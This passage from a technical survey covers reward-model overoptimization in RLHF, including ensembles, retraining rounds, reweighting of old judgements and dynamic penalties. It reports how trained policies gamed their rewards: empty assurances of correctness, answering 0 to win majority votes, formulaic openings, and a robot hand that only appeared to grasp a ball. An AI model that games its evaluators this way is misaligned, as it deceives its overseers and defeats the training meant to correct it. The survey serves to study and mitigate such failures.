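The researchers also read the outputs and found patterns that the ensembles had failed to prevent, even when the members differed in pretraining. On the assistant task, about 50% of replies were in list format, compared with about 8% in the human comparisons. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. News summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which is an easy way to avoid contradicting an article. Policies trained against individual members showed the same patterns.

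The comparisons partly explain these habits. Raters slightly favored longer summaries and summaries that copied more, and training greatly amplified both preferences. But lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so a simple preference for lists doesn't explain why lists became more common.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models in an ensemble extrapolate in the same way. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected outputs, where there is plenty of data, but far from the data every member can extend the same trend.

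Suppose longer summaries are better only up to 40 words, and all the training data lie below that length. Five reward models learn that each extra word adds about 0.1 points, and their estimates of this slope have a standard deviation of 0.01. At 100 words past the limit, they overrate the summary by 10 points on average, but their scores have a standard deviation of only 1. A variance penalty with c = 0.5 therefore deducts half a point. The penalty grows with the square of the excess length, but the penalized reward keeps rising until the summary is 1,000 words past the limit.

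Monteiro Paes and colleagues point to the training method as another possible source of shared error. Comparisons record which output is better but not by how much, so a reward model can fit them perfectly and still be far from the true reward. Training another ensemble member with a new seed wouldn't supply the missing information.

### Disagreement as a guide to error

Gleave and Irving (2022) had already found, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, that disagreement among ensemble members is a poor guide to error. They used an ensemble to choose which summary comparisons people should label (active learning). If members disagree most where the model has most to learn, labels for those comparisons should be especially useful. From each random batch of 16 comparisons, they selected the one with the most disagreement. After 4,096 labels, the resulting reward model was no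 more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

To find out why, they trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it to generate new labels. This gave them the true probability behind every label, so they could measure the ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variance in error. The ensemble's average predictions were nonetheless well calibrated, which shows that a reward model can give an accurate overall error rate without identifying which predictions are wrong.

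Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games had trained its networks from scratch and found that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement often helped. Eisenstein and colleagues later confirmed that different pretraining makes reward models more diverse. But Gleave and Irving tested only summarization, where choosing comparisons at random may be hard to beat, and they thought that ensembles of thousands of models might estimate uncertainty adequately.

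### Several evaluators and the same collapse

Using models from different developers should produce more varied errors than changing a seed. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, using grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Their policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, was rewarded based on the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the policy's solution was correct. When the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances that no other answer was logically possible.

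The researchers then averaged the judgments of four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training, as it had before. The policy found similar empty phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

Their reward averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities, so a single very low probability already reduced it sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is −1.16, which is worse than the −0.69 for four evaluators at 0.5. An exploit therefore couldn't succeed by raising three evaluators' probabilities if the fourth's stayed very low. However, the experiment didn't test an explicit penalty for disagreement, and its training objective had no KL penalty, which Coste and colleagues had found necessary alongside an ensemble.

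*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case of correlated voters. The policy sampled several answers to each science question, and an answer earned reward if it matched the majority. The policy eventually answered 0 regardless of the question, so every vote was unanimous and every answer earned full reward. In one example, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams in its reasoning, then gave 0 as the final answer.

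### More diverse members

One response to these failures is to make the ensemble members more different. Eisenstein and colleagues' results support this, since varying the pretraining worked better than varying the fine-tuning. But pretraining several language models takes a lot of compute, and the members tend to share more in methods that need less. In one comparison that *UMM-RM* (2025) cites, ensembles of small trainable adapters added to one model resisted exploitation better than ensembles of scoring layers on a shared network.

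Models can make the same mistakes even when separate companies each paid the full cost of training them. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" half a point. Other language models of roughly similar size judged the answers without seeing the correct ones. To teach the trained models to abstain, the researchers set each judge to accept only 35% of the answers the model gave before this training.

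At that setting, the judges rejected most correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Belgrade for Yugoslavia. Four judges from four labs made many of the same mistakes. When one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges did no better. The two policies trained against that vote refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they could name before training.

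These judges were too harsh, so the policies lost good answers rather than learning bad ones. Taking the minimum across judges would have made this worse, because a single judge could then reject an answer. The loss was also hard to notice because overall accuracy and the abstention rate were about the same as under equally strict random rejections.

Yue and Vance had more success with a less knowledgeable grader. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the policy and treated the majority answer as correct if at least 20 samples agreed. Because they fixed these votes in advance, the policy couldn't create agreement by learning to give the same answer every time. The trained policies refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about former-state capitals. When scored against the true answers, their average reward on new questions was within 0.2 points out of 100 of that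 of policies trained with an answer key. The method can still reward a wrong answer if the untrained policy gives it consistently. With one overconfident policy on one dataset, it fell 3.4 points short of training with an answer key until the researchers required more agreement.

### Estimates that account for distance

Eisenstein and colleagues recommend uncertainty estimates that explicitly reflect how far an output is from the reward model's training data. One of the methods in *RewardUQ* does this to some extent. It describes each output by a list of numerical features, z, taken from a language model, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. The uncertainty is

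√(zᵀH⁻¹z),

where H records how much the paired replies in the training data differed along each combination of features, plus a small constant.

Suppose there are two features and the constant is 1. In 99 training comparisons, the replies differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. The entries of H are then 100 and 1. An output with a value of 10 on the first feature has an uncertainty of 10/√100 = 1, while one with a value of 10 on the second has an uncertainty of 10. The uncertainty estimate is high where the comparisons provide no information, even if an ensemble's members happen to agree there.

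This method ranked best in most of the settings that *RewardUQ* tested, although an ensemble of small scoring networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. But it would miss some of the exploits described above. If the first feature is length, the data contain many comparisons of length, so the uncertainty stays low as summaries grow. The calculation assumes that reward changes linearly with each feature, so it can't detect that longer summaries stop being better. It also can't detect an exploit if the language model gives it nearly the same features as an ordinary output.

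A penalty based on an output's distance from the reward model's training data relies less on the diagnosis that exploitation comes from measurement error and more on local validity, the assumption that the reward model is reliable near the data it was trained on. The KL penalty also penalizes unfamiliar outputs, but it measures distance from the reference policy.

### Limits on what a search can exploit

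Afrin and Shihab offer a guarantee for best-of-n selection. They assume that the average error of an ensemble has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. If a search considers K candidates, the expected amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true quality is at most

√(2v log K),

plus any error that applies equally to every reply to that prompt. The winner's error can't be larger than the largest error among the candidates, and √(2v log K) limits the expected value of that maximum, as it did for the normal draws in the theory of Aouad and colleagues. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best candidate available, is at most twice as large.

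For an ensemble of five members with σ = 1, an error correlation of 0.6 gives v = 0.68. The bound is then about 2.2 points for 32 candidates, compared with 1.2 if the errors were uncorrelated. With 1,024 candidates, the bounds are 3.1 and 1.7. Exploitation therefore grows slowly with the number of candidates, as long as the assumption about the errors' tails holds.

To use the bound, an engineer has to know v, which includes the shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared error can't be determined from the members' scores alone. If a reply's true quality were two points lower and every member's error on it two points higher, the scores would not change. Estimating the shared error therefore requires evidence from outside the ensemble or further assumptions.

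A stronger judge can provide such evidence, but noise in its scores looks the same as error shared by all the ensemble's members. Two judges would solve this if their errors were unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. The researchers found that scores from two reward models of different families had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the models must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

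In their experiments, averaging four reward models from three families reduced error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones. They measured this against a single additional reward model, whose noise would make the four look more alike than they were. When choosing among 32 candidate replies from each of two small language models, the four-member ensemble overstated the winner's quality by 0.80 and 0.69 points, compared with 1.19 and 1.27 for a single member. The gap in quality between the chosen reply and the best candidate shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

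They also tried to certify an ensemble on GSM8K, where they could check answers exactly. With 80 pairs of answers, the statistical margin was 0.61, far larger than the typical variance estimate of 0.017, so the certificate guaranteed nothing useful. They calculate that a precise estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. The theory also doesn't fully cover reinforcement learning. It allows a search to respond to earlier scores only if the errors stay within the assumed limits, and a policy that learns from those scores can move to outputs where the errors exceed those limits.

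Much less outside evidence may be enough to improve training, even if it can't support a guarantee. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of their math problems, accuracy stayed stable through the long training that had previously ended in collapse. With answers for only 1%, accuracy declined slightly. Math problems have known answers, but for summaries and conversations the outside evidence usually has to come from raters, who can be wrong.

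## Retraining treats the reward model as out of date

Retraining brings the raters back during training to judge what the policy produces now. One round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two or more outputs for each of a batch of prompts.
2. Raters compare the outputs.
3. Engineers fit the reward model again, on the new comparisons alone or on old and new ones together.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model, and the next round begins.

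Some teams train a new policy from the initial model in each round, while others continue training the current one. In controlled experiments such as *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a gold reward model replaces the raters.

Retraining can change two parts of the gap between an output's score and its intended value, the shared error (A − J) and the varying error (S − A). It doesn't change the raters' own error (J − V) unless someone also changes the raters or their instructions. So retraining is enough only if the raters judge the new outputs correctly and the reward model can learn from those judgments before the policy finds something else to exploit.

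### Three ways to be out of date

Covariate shift occurs when a model's inputs change but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. Here, raters would still judge any given pair of summaries the same way, but the policy now writes summaries unlike those in the data. In the earlier example, each extra word improved a summary by about 0.1 points, up to 40 words. Suppose each word beyond 40 lowers the score by 0.1 points, and the reward model can learn only a straight line. From summaries of 20 to 40 words it learns a slope of +0.1, so the policy writes longer ones. From summaries of 40 to 60 words it would learn −0.1. The old labels are still correct, but the line that fits them is wrong for the summaries the policy now writes. A more flexible reward model could learn both slopes if it had enough labels from both ranges. Covariate shift therefore does harm only when the reward model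 is too simple to represent the raters' standard or has too little data on the new kind of output.

When the standard changes, the old labels themselves become wrong. Suppose three quarters of the comparisons between flattering and blunt replies date from a time when raters always preferred flattery, and the rest all favor bluntness. A reward model that fits this mixture will still score the flattering reply about 1.1 points (log 3) higher. On this view, the reward model specifies what the designers want, so they have to revise it when they change their minds, even if the policy hasn't changed.

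The third possibility is that the standard is fixed and the old labels are correct, but training pushes the policy toward the reward model's errors, so the policy moves to another exploit after each fix. Suppose there are 100 exploits and each round of retraining closes the one that currently earns the most reward. If the engineers keep all their labels, they need 100 rounds to close them all. If they fit each reward model to only the latest labels, the first exploit may reopen once its examples leave the data, and the policy could cycle through the same few exploits forever.

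These diagnoses lead to different advice about running the loop:

| | Covariate shift | Changing standard | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judgements | Keep them, with more weight on those that resemble current outputs | Discard or relabel those that reflect the old standard | Keep them all, especially those on past exploits |
| When to retrain | When the policy has moved away from the data | When the standard changes | As soon as a new exploit becomes common |
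| When to stop | When the policy settles and the data cover its outputs | When the standard settles | When training finds no new exploits, which may never happen |

### From Atari games to chatbots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of one- or two-second video clips. The policy trained while raters compared clips and the reward model learned from their comparisons. The rate of requests for comparisons started high and halved each time the length of training doubled. This schedule was a compromise between having a good reward model from the start and updating it as the policy reached new situations.

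In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning rather than throughout training. The policies did poorly, and some behaved bizarrely. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The researchers attributed the failures to a change in the situations the policy visited (covariate shift), which meant that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A program labeled the comparisons using the true reward, so a change in the labeling standard can't explain the result.

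A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested what happens when a trained reward model stops learning (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). They froze the reward model from the most successful run on each of nine games and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward models had learned alongside them. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because it found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed.

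These frozen reward models had learned from up to 6,800 comparisons collected throughout a successful run. But their labels covered one agent's path through the game, and the new agent presumably took a different one. A reward model that is up to date for one policy can therefore be out of date for another.

Ibarz and colleagues described retraining as a contest in which annotators can mark down an exploit as soon as it becomes common in the agent's behavior. They compared this to adversarial training, where a network learns from inputs designed to fool it. The annotators' corrections seem to have worked in these games. Reward hacking persisted only when the feedback was frozen, although some agents with ongoing feedback went through periods in which their score fell as their predicted reward rose.

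Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, reprinted the frozen-model result and gave two reasons for collecting feedback during training. The first is covariate shift: feedback adapts the reward model to the situations the agent now visits. The second is a contest between the agent and its users, in which feedback lets users spot and correct attempts to exploit the reward. They also pointed out that feedback on an agent's behavior is only reactive, because an exploit has to happen before anyone can label it.

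Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic brought the loop to chatbots in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their reward models became less reliable at higher scores, and they believed this was because they lacked data on replies that good. They therefore used their best policies to collect new comparisons, mixed these with the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and proposed to repeat the process indefinitely. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied, they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

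A controlled experiment supported the method. One policy trained with about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. Another trained with the same number, split evenly among the original data, replies chosen by best-of-n selection and replies from the retrained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the improvement didn't come from more data. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the retrained policies' replies and how much from best-of-n selection.

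The same project had another problem, closer to a changing standard. Early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. In the conversations meant to provoke harmful replies, raters were told to choose the more harmful reply, so their choices taught the policy what to avoid but not what a thoughtful answer would look like. Bai and colleagues partly solved this by training on more requests for help, and they hoped in future to ask raters for the best reply instead. Collecting more comparisons under the old instructions would not have filled the gap, because raters would still have been choosing the more harmful reply.

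Meta's Llama 2 project also used the loop. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both projects typically ran a round about once a week, and Llama 2 kept its initial 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the data throughout. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) cites the two projects as evidence that the loop works, and attributes the benefit to better coverage of outputs outside the original data. This explanation treats the problem as covariate shift, which is consistent with keeping the old comparisons. Mathematical treatments often assume that the standard for judging outputs is fixed. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), for instance, the same preference function generates every comparison in every round.

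### A reward model that updates at every step

Retraining happens in weekly rounds partly because of cost. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated annotation and retraining as expensive and slow. Developers can update a reward model much more often if nobody has to supply new judgements. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) updated one at every training step in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*.

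Their policy was itself a judge, a language model that compares two replies, writes a critique and then picks the better one. Rewarding only correct picks is risky because the policy can guess. Even leading models wrote flawed critiques for 20–30% of their correct picks. The team therefore gave extra reward for critiques that made the same main points as a human critique. Only some of their examples had human critiques, so they trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict this reward for the others.

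Each training step first updated MetaRM on the policy's newest critiques of the examples that had human critiques. The updated MetaRM then scored the policy's critiques of the other examples. The updates were meant to address covariate shift. The policy's critiques change during training, so a MetaRM fitted to early ones may misjudge later ones. A frozen MetaRM started out about as accurate as the updated one but gradually got worse, while the updated one stayed accurate.

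Another language model measured how closely each new critique matched the human critiques, which never changed, so the standard was fixed, as covariate shift requires. But a contest between the policy and MetaRM could produce the same decline, because the policy also earned reward from MetaRM's mistakes. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the whole method lengthened each training step from 156 to 196 seconds.

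### What several rounds should gain

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict the benefit of retraining. In a single run, gold reward is d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Now divide the same distance into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round covers a distance of d/k and earns

(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)).

Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, all k rounds together earn

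d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. With the earlier illustrative values of α = 2 and β = 0.6, a single run to d = 10 gains about 6.2 points, and four rounds over the same distance gain about 14.5. The first quarter of the single run adds 3.6 points and the last quarter only about 0.25, whereas each of the four rounds adds 3.6.

The prediction assumes that distances add up from round to round. Gao and colleagues based this on their own runs, where KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew steadily. The prediction also assumes that α and β stay the same, meaning each new reward model is as good a guide from its starting point as the first one was.

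Results from Bai and colleagues cast some doubt on the second assumption. Their final reward model, trained on all the data, agreed with raters on 74% of the original comparisons. Agreement fell to 70% for comparisons between replies chosen by best-of-n selection and 67% for those between the retrained policies' replies. As the replies improved, the differences between them became harder to judge. If this also makes each new reward model less accurate for its policy, later rounds will gain less than the formula predicts.

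The formula must also fail when the rounds are very short. With ten rounds, each covers a distance of 1, so the logarithm is zero and the total is αd, or 20 points. With more rounds, the β term adds to the total instead of subtracting from it, and the formula predicts about 34 points for a hundred rounds. Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to hold only up to some number of rounds, but didn't know how many. Retraining repeats the steep early part of the curve, where their formula is least reliable.

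The number of rounds affects only the β term. Gao and colleagues attribute that term mostly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar outputs, which new data can correct. They link the α term to noise in the reward model, which makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward from the start. Retraining doesn't remove this effect, because the new reward model has new noise that the policy also exploits. For example, if proxy reward rises by 3 points per unit of distance and α is 2, the noise lowers gold reward by 10 points relative to proxy reward by d = 10, whether training takes one round or four.

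This conclusion follows from the assumption that α stays constant, so it isn't separate evidence. If engineers keep their old comparisons, the dataset grows with every round, which could reduce the noise and raise α.

The formula also leaves out the raters' own errors. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. If the same people judged more videos from the same angle, they would reward the trick again. Ibarz and colleagues saw a similar problem even when people gave feedback throughout training. Annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, and the resulting rewards trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behavior.

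### Reweighting old judgements

If covariate shift is the problem, the old labels are still correct and it may be possible to reuse them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), tests this idea. The method refits the reward model on the original comparisons but gives more weight to those between outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. For a prompt x with outputs y₁ and y₀, the weight is

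w = [π(y₁|x) · π(y₀|x)] / [ρ(y₁|x) · ρ(y₀|x)],

where π is the current policy and ρ is the policy that wrote the outputs. If both outputs are now three times as likely as before, the pair gets a weight of 9. If one is half as likely and the other a tenth as likely, the weight is 0.05.

The full ratio would also include the probability that raters prefer y₁ to y₀, once under the current standard and once under the old one. The method assumes these two probabilities are equal, so they cancel. If the standard had changed, they wouldn't cancel, and the engineers would need new judgements to find the current standard.

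The paper argues that even unlimited comparisons from the initial policy may not be enough. Some reward models can only approximate the raters' standard, and the approximation that best fits the initial policy's outputs generally isn't the best for a later policy's. A toy experiment shows this effect with a very small network and a bumpy reward over a two-dimensional space. The network was accurate near the initial policy but less so as the policy moved away. Ordinary training stalled, while three rounds with reweighting came close to the best possible policy.

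The language-model experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot instructions, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. Each round trained the policy on 100,000 samples, refitted the reward model with new weights, and reset the KL penalty's reference policy to the current policy. After three rounds, Pythia 1B's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% after ordinary PPO training of the same length. The win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and from 47.3% to 75.4% for Pythia 2.8B. The gains on chatbot instructions were only about three percentage points. In another summary test, with GPT-4.1 Nano supplying the labels and judging the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

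The method used no new judgements, so it couldn't have worked by teaching the reward model a revised standard. In this setting, covariate shift explains the results better than a changing standard does. The experiment suggests that old labels can contain information that ordinary training doesn't use. But the judge was the same throughout, so the standard had no chance to change, and the results can't show how often standards change in real projects.

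Even the case for covariate shift is weaker than it appears from the win rates, because the language-model experiments hardly used the weights. Such weights can vary enormously, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become a million times as likely under the current policy then counts only about 1.4% more than a pair whose likelihood hasn't changed. Increasing the exponent to as much as 0.03 didn't improve the results, although every setting beat ordinary PPO.

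Much of the gain came from moving the reference policy. In a comparison using one random seed, Pythia 1B won 59.6% of the time with ordinary PPO and 67.5% when the researchers moved the reference policy but kept the first reward model. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. The remaining gain could come from the weights or from refitting itself, because a new reward model may have different random errors from the last one. Refitting on the same comparisons without weights would have helped separate these explanations.

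Refitting the reward model more often made the results worse, although correcting covariate shift would call for refitting whenever the policy changes. Each switch to a refitted model also reset the network that PPO uses to predict future reward, and the researchers suspect that its poor early predictions misled the policy. With 100,000 samples per round, later rounds brought smaller gains, and the win rate rose from 74.4% after four rounds to 74.9% after five. Gains should eventually level off like this if retraining corrects covariate shift, but also if it has used up the information in the labels. Reweighting can only emphasize outputs that raters have already compared, so it cannot add examples of an exploit that is missing from the old data.

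## How far retraining has worked, and where it has failed

The most systematic test of retraining is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, in which Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi ran the loop for four rounds. A gold model of 7 billion parameters played the part of the raters. In each round it compared the latest policy's replies to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm. The researchers then trained a reward model of 70 million or 160 million parameters and ran 6,000 steps of PPO on a policy of 410 million, in most cases with eight random seeds. They varied how each round used the results of earlier ones:

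- The reward model trained on only the newest comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on a sample from all rounds that was no larger than a single round.
- The reward came from the newest reward model, from the mean or minimum of all the reward models so far, or from one model whose parameters were the average of theirs.
- The policy started from the original supervised model, from the latest policy, or from a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point.

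Retraining clearly helped. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. With data pooled across rounds and the policy restarted each time, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, and by the fourth round gold reward stayed positive even at high divergences. But the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained under every combination of choices. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that they moved apart again at high divergences in every round, which the averages had partly hidden.

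### What the success of pooled data shows

Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had about 4,000 comparisons, while the alternatives had 1,000. A sample of 1,000 drawn from all the rounds did only slightly better than the newest 1,000, so pooling probably helped mostly by providing more data. Extra data may be unusually valuable at this scale, since Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

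Fresh data also helped. A reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons did much better in the fourth round than the original had in the first, although it had no more labels. Covariate shift would produce this improvement because the new comparisons cover outputs missing from the original data. A contest between the policy and the raters would too, but it would also make old exploits return once their examples leave the data. Mixing in old comparisons helped little, so the return of old exploits probably wasn't a large effect over four rounds.

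A changing standard would be a reason to favor recent data. The experiment can't test this diagnosis because the same gold model labeled every round, which kept the standard fixed. Its result supports keeping old judgements only while the standard stays the same.

Combining reward models was less effective than pooling data. At 70 million parameters, averaging the scores of all the reward models did no better than using the newest one. At 160 million, taking the mean or minimum score worked much better and came close to pooling data by the fourth round.

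### Policies that did not recover

The choice of starting policy mattered because a better reward model doesn't automatically repair a damaged policy. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that used the same mix of data but restarted from the supervised model improved every round. Policies that began from the blended starting point improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

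Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the policy's outputs becoming less varied. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the policy still produces, so once a policy has settled on a few bad outputs, even a corrected reward model has few better ones to reward. Continuing from the current policy did work in the experiments with reference resets, but the KL weight here was only 0.0001. At that weight, the penalty for a policy 200 nats from its reference was only 0.02 points, so little stopped it from going far past the peak of gold reward before the next round began.

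The paper's appendix applies a theory of performative prediction, which studies models that influence the data they are meant to predict, to the question of whether more rounds of retraining would eventually close the gap. A reward model is stable if training a policy against it and then refitting it on that policy's outputs produces the same reward model. The theory guarantees steady convergence to a stable reward model if the training loss is well behaved and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs.

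Reinforcement learning generally breaks the second condition. With a KL weight of 0.0001, raising an output's score by 0.001 points multiplies its odds at the exact optimum by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Real training stops well short of that optimum, and retraining may still converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. A stable reward model could also be wrong if it has learned the raters' mistakes.

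### A retrained reward model with new exploits

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) retrained a reward model on exploits they had already identified. The policy, a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote replies as a counselor. Its reward model had learned from about 30,000 comparisons based on annotations by clinical psychologists. They measured quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the counselor from 1 to 6. Over 200 training steps the reward kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.39. By then about 60% of the policy's replies began with "Okay".

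To correct the reward model, the researchers built about 15,000 new pairs from replies generated during training. The preferred reply in each pair showed none of the known exploits and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model. The rejected reply showed at least one exploit. They added these pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model, which had 78.61% accuracy on test comparisons, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When they trained a policy against the new model, its MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with the first policy.

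Baldo and colleagues report that the new exploits were mostly different from the old ones, which fits the contest diagnosis. Some look like overcorrections. Many of the original exploits padded the reply with explanations and reassurance, while the new ones included curt sign-offs such as "Talk soon." But asking several questions at once appeared among both the old and new exploits, so the new pairs didn't fully remove even a known exploit. Test accuracy didn't reveal these problems, perhaps because ordinary test comparisons contain few of the replies that a heavily optimized policy writes.

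This trial covered only one round of retraining, and no person judged the new pairs. The old reward model also helped choose the preferred replies, so those replies could contain an exploit that the researchers hadn't listed.

Explicit penalties worked better. In the researchers' method, called Dynalize, a large language model reads 32 recent replies and their scores every five training steps. It can then describe one new behavior that the reward model seems to favor wrongly. A smaller model checks later replies for every behavior on the list, and the reward becomes

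(reward-model score) − 0.5 · (number of listed behaviors in the reply).

A reply that scores 1.2 but shows two listed behaviors earns 0.2 after penalties, less than one that scores 0.8 and shows none. A penalty leaves the list when the policy's replies no longer trigger it.

With these penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. In a second task, creative writing, the benchmark score ended at 60.8 out of 100, compared with 56.0 without penalties. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, but two other judges found gains at least as large in counseling. About half of the counseling gain came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic phrases. Many of the penalties target nearly the same qualities. The score for clinical accuracy rose less, from 3.54 to 3.73.

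Penalties and retraining differed in two ways, and the study doesn't show which mattered more. The list of penalties could change up to 40 times during a run, whereas the reward model changed once, between runs. A penalty also specifies what is wrong with a reply, while a reward model has to learn it from examples.

Penalties can also express flaws that appear only across many replies, which comparisons of single replies cannot. A rater comparing two replies has little reason to mark one down for opening with "Okay", since that is harmless in a single reply. It becomes a flaw only when most replies do it, and noticing that requires reading many replies together.

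### Refitting the reward model at every step

Continually refitting the reward model helped in a study of video generation but wasn't enough by itself. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their reward model scored the generator's compressed internal representation of an unfinished video, which saves a lot of computation but gives the generator a very direct route to the reward model's errors. With a fixed reward model, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, but the share of videos with real movement fell from 68% to 28% and image quality declined. The researchers blame covariate shift, meaning that within a few hundred updates the generator's outputs had moved outside the range covered by the reward model's training data.

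In this method, the scoring layers of the reward model train for ten steps before each generator step. They learn to rank a good real video above both the generator's newest attempt at the same prompt and a poor real video. The second comparison helps the reward model learn about quality as well as whether a video is real. The real videos and their rankings come from an existing dataset, so the method needs no new judgements.

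Retraining the reward model without further safeguards delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. In one version, the reward model kept learning, but the generator was trained only to reach a fixed high score. The share of moving videos rose to between 84% and 90%, depending on the learning rate, then fell below 20%. By then the generator was making almost still videos, which score well on consistency between frames.

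The full method replaces the fixed target with the score of a matching real video. If h is the real video's score and g is the generated video's score, this part of the generator's loss is

max(0, h − g).

When h = 1.2 and g = 0.9, the loss is 0.3. The loss reaches zero when g reaches 1.2, and raising g further brings no benefit. Another term keeps the reward model's internal features for generated videos close to those for real ones. With both terms, 86.7% of videos had real movement at step 600, and the average of six quality measures was 84.1, up from 81.4 before training.

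The improvement in overall quality is less certain than it appears from those averages. The paper's appendix lists two runs with the same two terms, also at step 600, that average only 81.0 and 81.4. The reported training is also fairly short. One run without safeguards didn't reach its lowest point until step 750, so a slow decline under the full method could have gone unnoticed.

CoRE differed from the counseling experiment in more than how often the reward model was updated. It compared the generator's videos with a fixed set of real ones, which the generator couldn't influence, and gave the generator no extra reward for scoring higher than the real videos. In the counseling experiment, the policy could always earn more by raising its score, and the reward model's new labels came partly from the old reward model.

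The collapse without safeguards suggests that these differences mattered at least as much as frequent refitting. Wang and colleagues, whose survey defined the proxy gap, warn that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. Real videos help because they add information from outside that loop. The approach suits tasks where matching good examples is enough, and would be harder to use where the policy must surpass them.

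### When the raters are wrong

In a gold-model experiment, new labels are correct by definition, but human raters make mistakes, and if a policy exploits those mistakes, fresh labels repeat them. For example, the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball had learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). People supplied new comparisons throughout training, so the reward model wasn't out of date. It had correctly learned what they approved of, but they couldn't judge depth from that camera angle.

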